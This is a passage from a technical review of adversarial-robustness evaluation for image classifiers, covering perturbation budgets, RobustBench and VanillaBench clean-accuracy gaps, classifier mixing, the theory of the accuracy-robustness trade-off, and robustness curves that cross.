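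A common budget ε keeps readers from mistaking a difference in test budgets for a difference in robustness. In Ding and colleagues' grid, the network trained at 8/255 lost 21 points of robust accuracy when the test budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255. If two papers tested similar networks at those two budgets, their results would differ widely because of the budget alone.

Announcing a fixed budget beforehand also makes comparisons fairer, because networks do best near the budget they trained at and developers can train for the one used in the test. Croce and colleagues cite Carlini's criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested networks against attacks other than the ones they had trained for and allowed excessively large perturbations. RobustBench matches its test to the networks' training. A stated budget also gives critics a definite claim to refute, since one better attack at 8/255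 is enough to lower a score.

Testing at more budgets also takes more computation. An image that survives AutoAttack has been through up to 1,900 steps of the first three attacks and 5,000 queries from the fourth. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, which withstands the attacks on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images, that makes about 14 million steps and 37 million queries. Repeating this at eight budgets would take several times as much computation, although an evaluator could save some by skipping images that had already failed at a smaller budget.

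The argument about compute is weaker for minimum-norm attacks, which estimate a distance for each image and so give results for every budget at once. FAB, a component of AutoAttack, is one such attack. *Optimization and Optimizers* recommends this approach and argues that robust accuracy at a preset ε is often a bad measure of robustness, because the distance for each image gives more information.

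Among the networks that Croce and colleagues collected, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on similar photographs from other sources. But many of these networks also had better clean accuracy, which could account for much of the correlation.

A common budget is less fair to developers with a different goal, such as MMA training's goal of a separate margin for each example. Ding and colleagues' MMA network ranks 84th out of 99 at 8/255, but the ranking can't show whether it does better at 16/255. Later comparisons confirm that the top network can change with ε.

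### What justifies 8/255

None of these advantages depends on the particular budget. A ranking at 6/255 would make models just as easy to compare and take no more computation. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from the literature, but Mądry and colleagues had made 8/255 the usual choice for CIFAR-10 without giving an argument for it.

Risse and colleagues list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10. The numerators seem to reflect programmers' habit of counting in powers of two. Risse and colleagues complain that, as far as they know, the standard budgets emerged without anyone justifying them, and *Optimization and Optimizers* repeated the complaint three years later.

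Risse and colleagues argue that whether a perturbation is small depends on the data, so the budget should be based on the data set's properties. The RobustBench budgets don't do this in any obvious way. CIFAR-100 has the same budget as CIFAR-10, although it has ten times as many classes and some, such as maples and oaks, are much harder to tell apart. Whether ImageNet's test is stricter or more lenient than CIFAR-10's depends on the norm. Its ℓ∞ budget is half as large, but its images are larger, so moving every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255.

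The usual requirement that the true label stay the same at least limits how large the budget can be. Suppose that for 5% of the test images, some change within ε makes people see a different class. A classifier that agrees with people about the changed images would be marked wrong on all of them, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 95%. A classifier could score higher only by giving the original label to some images that no longer show that class, so at budgets this large a higher score can mean a worse classifier.

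The estimate by Carlini and colleagues that most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at about 51/255 doesn't settle where the limit lies, because the argument above requires only a few images to be lost. An attacker could also change an image's label without making it unrecognisable, for example by making a cat look more like a dog, and a small, blurry cat may need only a slight change. The direct test is to show people images that an attacker has changed within the budget and ask them what they see.

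### Robust networks and human judgement

Reznik and colleagues compared people with robust networks on a different kind of image. They took four ImageNet classifiers, all trained at 4/255, and made images that two of them classified differently, for instance one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They did this by adjusting the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates images, until each of the two classifiers gave a high probability to its assigned class. Sixty people each judged 168 of the resulting 1,008 images by choosing between the two classes, which gave ten judgements per image.

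On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers were still close to 50% on images where all ten people agreed.

The 50% is less damning than it sounds, because the average over the four classifiers has to be about 50% however people answer. Two classifiers give opposite answers to each image, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. No classifier did better than the others, which is the real finding. Reznik and colleagues estimated by simulation that if one of the four had matched human judgement, it would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

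Their second comparison avoided this limitation by showing the same images to 17 other RobustBench networks that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

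The images were not limited to changes of 4/255 from any photograph, so the experiment doesn't show whether 4/255 is too large or too small. Adversarial training shapes a network's answers only within the budget around its training images, and the disagreements with people arose outside that budget. A high score on the ImageNet ranking is therefore weak evidence that a network and a person would put the boundary between two classes in the same place.

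## VanillaBench: what robust training costs in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists a clean accuracy next to every robust accuracy, but both belong to the defended network. To see how much clean accuracy the defence loses, a reader also needs the clean accuracy of a comparable ordinary network, trained without attacks. Bunzel collected such figures for VanillaBench, a July 2026 preprint named after "vanilla", the field's slang for undefended networks. It covers all 186 defended networks in RobustBench's four rankings for adversarial attacks. On average, their clean accuracy is 3.5 to 29.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks, depending on the data set and on which of these serve as the reference.

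A paper that reports only a robust network's clean and robust accuracy doesn't show how much clean accuracy the defence gave up. Suppose the network's clean accuracy is 84%. If an ordinary network scores 86% on the same task, the defence lowers clean accuracy by two points, which a company may accept in exchange for protection against attacks. If an ordinary network scores 94%, the drop is ten points and may make the robust network unusable.

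Bunzel gives some innocent reasons why authors leave out the third number. They are competing with earlier robust networks, and the network designs they use seldom lead the rankings of ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues did report it in 2017, when adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of their wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points.

### The size of the gap

No single ordinary network is the right reference, so Bunzel uses several. The best and median scores come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark results. Another reference is the best score up to the year in which the robust network appeared. The last is the score of an ordinary network with the same architecture, taken from the original papers and public code collections. The table shows how many points the robust networks fall below each reference on average:

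| Data set and budget | Best ordinary score | Below the best | Below the best of the time | Below the median | Below the same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

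The comparison by architecture comes closest to isolating the clean accuracy lost to robust training, because the other gaps also include the advantage of better network designs. Matching by year makes almost no difference, since ordinary networks reached their current records by 2020 on CIFAR and by 2022 on ImageNet.

These averages include many old and weak entries. The ten most robust networks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 trail the best ordinary network by 5.9 points of clean accuracy, about half the average gap for the whole ranking. The gap is 5.7 points in the ℓ2 ranking, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. So the most robust networks haven't lost the most clean accuracy. Better designs and more training data have raised both clean and robust accuracy.

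The gap has also shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average robust network from 2019 was 25 points below the best ordinary one, while the average from 2024 was about 14 points below. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period.

### Problems with the references

Only 90 of the 184 architecture matches are exact. For the other 94, Bunzel found no published score for the ordinary version and used the score of a related design instead. For example, the large WideResNet-70-16 gets the score of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

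At least one of these proxies is wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-*10* score. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real gap is probably closer to 6 points than to 20. The same error may affect other large networks in that ranking. The exact matches avoid it, but their average gap of 14.0 points comes from only ten networks.

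Even exact matches can understate the clean accuracy lost to robust training. For standard ImageNet designs, Bunzel uses scores from the original training recipes, although better recipes now exist. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ ranking also had extra training data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had. Such differences may explain why one robust ImageNet network scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary match.

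The references labelled "no extra data" are unreliable too. In all four rankings, the best score without extra data is identical to the best score overall. On ImageNet that score is 91.0%, which Bunzel credits to CoCa, a model trained on a huge collection of images and text. The label comes from Papers with Code, and Bunzel warns that it may miss models that used extra data. The gaps for the ten most robust networks are measured against these references, so they partly reflect the benefit of more data.

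The lists of ordinary scores also have flaws. The CIFAR-10 list gives 93.57% as the best score up to 2018, but Mądry and colleagues' undefended network had reached 95.2% in 2017. The ImageNet list goes down to 38.1% because it includes networks trained on only one or a few examples of each class, which makes its median a poor guide to a typical network.

Several figure captions don't match the tables. One caption puts the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 network below 64%, while the tables give an average of 87.5%. Another gives 93.58% as the median of the ten best ordinary ImageNet networks, which is higher than the best score in the tables. The captions probably date from an earlier draft. The tables agree with each other much better, and their exact matches give the best available estimate of the average loss in clean accuracy, roughly 4 to 14 points.

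### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

The smallest gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 4.27 points. Bunzel credits this result to MixedNUTS, but the gap implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, and MixedNUTS has 95.19%. The 95.23% belongs to a predecessor, adaptive smoothing, which Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. Both methods combine an ordinary network with a robust one.

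*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one by adding their class probabilities, weighted by α and 1 − α respectively. It treats the ordinary network's top class as 100% certain, so that network always adds 1 − α to that class's total.

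With α = 0.6 and a clean photograph of a cat, suppose the ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 1, while the robust one wrongly gives "dog" 0.50 and "cat" 0.40. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and "dog" 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, so its answer is correct despite the robust network's error. If an attacker makes the ordinary network give "dog" a probability of 1, but the robust one gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10, the mixture is still correct, with 0.51 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog".

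In general, the robust network determines the combined prediction when it scores its top class more than (1 − α)/α, here two thirds, above the ordinary network's top class. MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's scores using a formula with three adjustable constants, which widens the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. Neither network needs retraining. Adaptive smoothing instead trains another network to adjust the mixing weights for each image.

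The method identifies images on which the robust network has low confidence and passes them to a more accurate network. The conflict within the robust network remains. An attacker now only has to lower the robust network's confidence rather than change its answer, which is why mixing still slightly reduces robust accuracy.

### How often an attacker must strike

The break-even shares of attacked inputs given earlier, such as one in seven for Schmidt and colleagues' network, follow from a short formula. Let q be the share of inputs that somebody attacks, and suppose that the attacker has full knowledge of the network and uses the whole budget. The overall accuracy is then

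(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

If a robust network has C points less clean accuracy than an ordinary one and R points more robust accuracy, the two are equally accurate overall when

q = C / (C + R)

The network that Bunzel names as the most robust on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary network has 99.5% clean accuracy and presumably about zero robust accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy (C) is therefore 5.9 points and the difference in robust accuracy (R) is 75.28 points, so the break-even share of attacked inputs is C/(C + R) = 5.9/81.18, or about 7.3%. If 73 of every 1,000 inputs are attacked, each network gets about 922 right.

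The same calculation for the network that leads each ranking by AutoAttack score gives very different thresholds:

| Data set and budget | Clean and robust accuracy | Best ordinary score | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51%, 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60%, 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80%, 62.12% | 91.00% | 16.4% |
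| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13%, 44.78% | 96.08% | 31.9% |

All four are MeanSparse networks, whose AutoAttack scores are somewhat too high. Using the adapted attack's robust accuracy of 73.10% on CIFAR-10 raises the threshold only to 7.5%. The choice of reference model changes the threshold far more. If a developer would otherwise use an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 80.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, the threshold there falls from 31.9% to 11.2%.

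The break-even share of attacked inputs also depends on the attacker's budget, so a share calculated at one value of ε applies only to attackers with that budget. Ding and colleagues' network, trained with a fixed budget of 8/255, had 85.1% clean accuracy. Against an ordinary network with 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy, it breaks even when 17.6% of inputs are attacked, if attackers are limited to 8/255. At 16/255 its robust accuracy is only 12.3%, and the break-even share rises to 44.6%.

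So far, we have treated all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, R in the formula becomes k × R. With k = 100, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops from 7.3% to 0.08%, or about one input in 1,300. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, expect designers to forgo robustness if it reduces accuracy, because a self-driving car sees far more ordinary street signs than tampered ones. This argument is weak for a car, because a single misread sign can kill someone. Attackers will also probably try harder against a system they know is undefended, which would raise the share of attacked inputs.

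### An example where the conflict is unavoidable

Bunzel cites *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) for the view that the trade-off is inherent. The paper's proof uses an artificial classification task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first entry of the input equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of the other d entries is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on ηy, where η is small.

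Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. Each noisy entry points to the right label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 entries shrinks the noise to 0.01 but leaves the signal at 0.03, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can move the centre of every noisy entry from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier's accuracy then falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first entry is safe, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into a negative number. Its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

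Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. Among 10,000 inputs, the first entry agrees with the label in about 9,500 and disagrees in about 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it classifies at least 400 of those 500 correctly, and on these its answer must contradict the first entry.

Now the attacker takes the 9,500 inputs whose first entry is correct and shifts their noisy entries towards the wrong label. These inputs then look exactly like those in the group of 500 that have the opposite label, so the classifier picks the label opposite to the first entry at least 80% of the time, which is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 20% of 9,500 inputs, or 19% of the total. In general, a clean error rate of e limits robust accuracy to 19e, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy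 has at most 76% robust accuracy.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so more data can't help. In the model by Schmidt and colleagues, which also spreads weak evidence over many entries, enough examples do restore robust accuracy, because the signal in each entry is larger than the attacker's budget. Here, the budget is twice the signal.

### Distances between classes

Photographs may not behave like this artificial task. The simplest conflict occurs when two images from different classes are so close that an attacker can turn both into the same image. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it must be wrong about one of the originals. If the two are a distance D apart, this becomes possible when ε reaches D/2, because the attacker can then move each image halfway to the other.

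Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, using 10,000 images from each of several data sets. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.27, and they write that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from a budget of about 0.25. That threshold is about twice as large as it should be. A budget of 0.27 lets an attacker turn one image into the other, but half of that, about 34/255, is enough to turn both into the same intermediate image.

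Yang and colleagues made the same measurement on full training sets and compared the distances with 2ε, which is the correct test. The table converts both sets of results into half-distances, in units of 1/255:

| Data set | A common test budget | Half the smallest distance, Risse and colleagues | Half the smallest distance, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76 | 112 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 34 | 27 |
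| SVHN | 8 | – | 12 |
| German traffic signs | 4 | 9 | – |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 1.3 | – | 23 |

The SVHN result excludes three faulty images, including a duplicate with two different labels. Every half-distance is larger than the budget beside it, so perturbations within these budgets cannot make two measured images with different labels identical.

For traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, and half of that is about 9/255, just above a budget of 8/255. The smallest distance can shrink but not grow in a larger sample, and it did shrink for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a budget of 8/255 might already produce a conflict in the full set of traffic signs. Even one conflict makes *perfect* robust accuracy impossible, but it forces an error on only one image, so the score doesn't change noticeably until many pairs conflict.

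Yang and colleagues go further and prove that a perfect classifier is possible if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest image that each class could ever contain, then picks the closest class. With a smallest distance between classes of 54/255, as in CIFAR-10, and a budget of 8/255, an attacked cat is still within 8/255 of a cat and at least 46/255 from any dog, so the classifier labels it correctly, as it does every other image, attacked or not.

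They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the task. The theorem supports this only if the distances hold for all images that could occur, as they acknowledge, but they measured the distances only for images in a data set.

In a sample of 10,000 inputs from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the values used above, the closest pair with different labels would be roughly 4.4 apart in ℓ∞, because two lists of 10,000 random numbers almost always differ a lot somewhere. The budget in that example is 0.06, so the distance test would show the classes separated by more than 30 times 2ε, even though the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is certain. Yang and colleagues object that the task doesn't have separated classes. That is true in the limit of infinite data, but a finite sample wouldn't reveal it. The distance test may have the same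 problem on CIFAR-10, since its images are also long lists of numbers.

The distances show that the known images do not force a classifier to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues also cite two studies that support this, in which the lowest possible robust error calculated for standard data sets is zero at typical budgets.

### What limited data can explain

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for a family of artificial tasks, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every task, yet any learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely better than guessing. The label depends on the signs of several input entries, which a small perturbation can't change, but the rule is too complicated to work out from the training examples. One further entry also reveals the label. A simple linear classifier learns to use it and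 scores 100% on clean test data, but an attacker can override that entry.

Limited data can reduce *clean* accuracy as well. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a staircase function, flat around each whole number and one step higher around the next. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, where a straight line gives the right output. Ordinary training on 40 examples fits this line. Robust training requires the output to stay constant around each training input, so it produces a staircase, but with so few examples many steps are at the wrong height. With 25,000 examples the steps are right, and robust training has lower error than ordinary training even on clean inputs.

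If the true function is flat everywhere, robust training helps from the start, because the constraint makes the answer simpler. The same benefit appeared on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network had a lower clean error than the ordinary one.

A correct extra training example can increase a model's test error, as a simplified version of a calculation in Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, shows. Suppose the correct output is the first of two input entries, so the true weights are (1, 0), and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples. With no examples, it sets both weights to zero. After one example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 1, it chooses (½, ½), which moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the entries have variances of 1 and 10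 in test inputs, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. Enough further examples would correct both weights.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified all its training images correctly, with or without an attack, so its 7.9-point loss of clean accuracy appeared only on new images. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks narrowed as the training set grew. They extrapolate that the gap would close with enough data, though no experiment has used that much.

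Tsipras and colleagues report nearly the opposite pattern. In their experiments, adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurt it once the training set was large. Both findings could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical study in which the gap at small budgets first grows with more data and then disappears, while the gap at budgets large enough to change the true answer remains no matter how much data is added.

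A more direct test is to add data and see what happens. In robust self-training, a developer first trains an ordinary network on the labeled images, uses it to label a large pile of unlabeled ones, and then runs adversarial training on everything. Raghunathan and colleagues did this with 500,000 unlabeled photographs and attacked the results with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
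|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabeled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raise adversarial training's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7. Its clean accuracy is then 3.4 points below that of the ordinary network trained without extra data. But ordinary training benefits from the same images, so it is fairer to compare the two networks when both use them. On that comparison, the extra data narrows the clean accuracy gap from 7.9 points to 4.6, a reduction of about two fifths.

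Better use of the existing data helps too, though unevenly. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, the gap in clean accuracy between the robust network and an ordinary one fell from 4.0 points to 2.6, and robust accuracy rose by 8 points. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy gap fell only from 8.3 points to 7.4. They measured robust accuracy with short PGD attacks, so the gains in robust accuracy are less certain than those in clean accuracy.

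The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Training on rotated images helps on clean images because rotated photographs may well occur in ordinary use, whereas cameras don't add ℓ∞ perturbations designed to fool a network.

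The remaining disagreement is over whether human vision shows that a network can be robust without losing accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a person doesn't notice a small ℓ∞ perturbation, so at least one classifier is both accurate and robust, and enough data should lead a network to something similar. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use faint patterns that people ignore. If that is true of CIFAR-10, some of the 5.9-point gap in clean accuracy between the best ordinary network and the most robust one may depend on patterns that an attacker can override at 8/255. In that case, more data would not let a robust network close that part of the gap without becoming less robust.

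## Five CIFAR-10 classifiers whose order depends on the budget

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 are two points on a robustness curve. If two classifiers' curves cross, each is more robust than the other at some budgets, which a test at a single ε can't show. Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks and got a different order at each of three budgets. The adversarially trained network was the most robust of the five at 1/255, but the least robust of the four defended ones at 8/255.

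### The advice to report curves

In early 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against ε, mainly to catch faulty attacks. The plot should continue until accuracy reaches zero, because an attacker with no limit on ε can replace the image with one from another class. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is probably faulty.

They also explain how to draw the curve efficiently with a fixed-budget attack such as PGD. The evaluator uses binary search to find each image's distance. If the attack succeeds at 16/255, the evaluator tries 8/255 next, and if that fails, 12/255. Placing an image among 32 possible budgets this way takes five attacks instead of 32.

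In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) named the curve and proposed it as a replacement for scores at a single ε. They plot errors, so their curve starts at the ordinary error rate and never falls as ε grows. They distinguish it from a margin curve, which counts every input for which some change within ε flips the predicted label, whether or not that label was correct. The classifier that answers "cat" to every input has a margin curve of zero at every budget, because no change flips its label, but its robustness curve stays at 90% error.

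Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, went further and urged researchers to make such curves their main measure. They ran 15 attacks on 16 networks and found that the order of two defences could change with the budget or the number of attack steps. For example, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had higher clean accuracy than TRADES, 87.3% to 84.9%. At 8/255, TRADES had higher robust accuracy, 56.8% to 48.3%, under an attack very similar to PGD. At 0.15, or about 38/255, the adversarially trained network was ahead again.

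These two curves cross twice, but the second crossing, at 38/255, matters less. An attacker with that budget can make some pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes identical, so robust accuracy there no longer measures only the classifier's mistakes.

### Five ways to train a small network

Risse and colleagues used networks that other researchers had published. All five had the same design, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 units and an output layer. That comes to fewer than a quarter of a million weights, which is tiny by the standards of RobustBench. They differed in how their developers had trained them:

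- **Ordinary training**, without any defence.
- **Adversarial training**, the method of Mądry and colleagues.
- **Provable training (KW)**, named after Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. It doesn't attack the network. It calculates an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change could cause, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit.
- **Margin training combined with adversarial training (MMR + AT)**, which adds a penalty when the decision boundary comes too close to a training image.
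- **Margin training for two norms (MMR-UNIV)**, which applies the penalty to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances together, without adversarial training.

The margin penalty comes from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018). Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network divides the space of possible images into regions and behaves like a linear classifier inside each one, where the margin formula for linear classifiers gives the distance to the decision boundary.

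Suppose an image is 0.05 from the edge of its region. If the formula gives 0.03, the decision boundary lies inside the region and 0.03 is the exact distance. If the formula gives 0.08, the network may behave differently past the region's edge, so we know only that no change smaller than 0.05 flips the label. The penalty therefore pushes both the decision boundary and the region's edge away from the image. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) added the second norm and proved that guarantees for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together imply one for every norm in between, including ℓ2.

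The results below are robust accuracies. Risse and colleagues report robust error, so an accuracy of 62% here is an error of 0.38 in their paper.

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR + AT | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error of the five at 1/255. At 4/255, KW has the lowest error, 0.57, compared with 0.68 for adversarial training. At 8/255, KW's error is 0.73 and adversarial training's is 0.92, by then also higher than MMR-UNIV's.

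Adversarial training starts higher than KW but falls faster. Between 1/255 and 4/255, it loses about 10 points for each additional 1/255, while KW loses fewer than 5. If both curves were straight over that range, they would cross at about 2/255, one of the usual test budgets for CIFAR-10.

The reversals aren't equally well supported. MMR-UNIV leads adversarial training by only 0.01 at 8/255, and because of rounding the true difference could be close to zero. KW's leads of 11 and 19 points are much larger than rounding or sampling error could explain.

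A stronger attack might still change these results. Risse and colleagues used PGD with the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks. This is a weaker test than AutoAttack and may overstate some networks' robustness more than others'. AutoAttack has lowered several published scores by more than 10 points, so a better attack could conceivably remove KW's lead at 4/255. The lead at 8/255 would be harder to remove, because adversarial training's robust accuracy there is already only 8%.

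The table is also weak evidence about which method is best at 8/255. The developers trained the MMR + AT network for only 2/255, far below that budget, and probably used a similar budget for the others from the same collection. A larger training budget was enough to put adversarial training back ahead. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an adversarially trained network with a training budget of 8/255 kept 48.3% accuracy at 8/255, while a network from the same family of provable methods as KW, trained for 2/255, kept 34.3%.

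### Why the curves cross

Take model A from the first section, whose ten test inputs have distances of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14 in units of 1/255. Suppose a model B has these distances for the same ten inputs:

0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10

| ε (in units of 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% |
| 8 | 40% | 80% |
| 12 | 10% | 0% |

Model A has higher clean accuracy than model B, but model B is twice as accurate at a budget of 8/255. At 12/255, model A is more accurate again. Both models score 80% at 2/255 and 30% at 9/255.

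A curve drops whenever ε reaches another input's distance, so its shape depends on how the distances are spread. Model A's distances are spread widely, so its curve slopes down steadily. Model B's are nearly all 9 or 10, so its curve stays flat and then drops sharply. Two curves avoid crossing only if one model has at least as many inputs still classified correctly as the other at every budget.

### How many times two classifiers can swap places

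Risse and colleagues prove that two classifiers can switch order at almost any budget. For any two finite sets of positive budgets with no budget in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other.

The idea of the proof is to put the two classifiers' boundaries far apart and place inputs near each one at chosen distances. Suppose we want classifier C to win at budgets 2 and 6, and classifier D to win at 4 and 8. Each input is a number. C answers "positive" above −100, and D answers "positive" above 100. We use seven inputs:

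- one positive input at 101 and two at 105, which lie close to D's boundary
- two negative inputs at −103 and two at −107, which lie close to C's boundary

Both classifiers get all seven right when nobody attacks. As the budget grows, the attacker reaches inputs near one boundary and then the other:

| ε | Inputs C still gets right | Inputs D still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
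| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |

Each pair of newly reached inputs turns a lead of one into a deficit of one. We can produce as many reversals as we like by placing more pairs at larger distances. If the same classifier should win at several consecutive budgets in the list, we place no pairs at distances between them.

This theorem shows what can happen, but real photographs needn't behave this way. The number of large reversals is also limited, because neither accuracy curve can rise as the budget grows. To turn a lead of m points into a deficit of m points, the leader's accuracy has to fall by at least 2m points, and the two classifiers have at most 200 points to lose between them. If they swap places ten times, at least one of the leads is therefore 10 points or less. The crossings that could mislead somebody choosing a classifier are the few large ones, like those in the CIFAR-10 table.

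### Clean accuracy is the start of the curve

A classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0 is its clean accuracy, so the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is one case of robust-accuracy curves crossing. An ordinary network's curve starts above a robust network's and falls below it by the time ε reaches the test budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* argues much the same, describing the ordinary network as the more robust of the two at ε = 0 and the other as more robust at a larger ε.

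In the CIFAR-10 table, the ordinary network's robust accuracy is already 22 points below the adversarially trained network's at a budget of 1/255, which is one step of an image's colour scale. If the ordinary network had the higher clean accuracy, as ordinary networks usually do, the two accuracy curves cross at a budget smaller than 1/255.

Göpfert and colleagues plotted curves for the artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues, in which one classifier averages thousands of noisy entries and another relies on a single entry that is correct 95% of the time. With the values used in the previous section, the average is centred on 0.03 in favour of the correct label, with noise of 0.01. An attacker with budget ε moves the centre to 0.03 − ε, which has these effects:

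| ε | Averaging classifier | Single-entry classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.0136 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

The averaging classifier is the better choice against any attacker with a perturbation budget below about 0.0136, but it is useless at 0.06, the budget in Tsipras and colleagues' proof.

The same kind of trade-off occurs between two positive budgets, where the developer gives up accuracy against weak attackers to gain some against strong ones. In Ding and colleagues' grid, the higher training budget slightly improved robust accuracy at 8/255 but lowered it by 3.8 points at 4/255.

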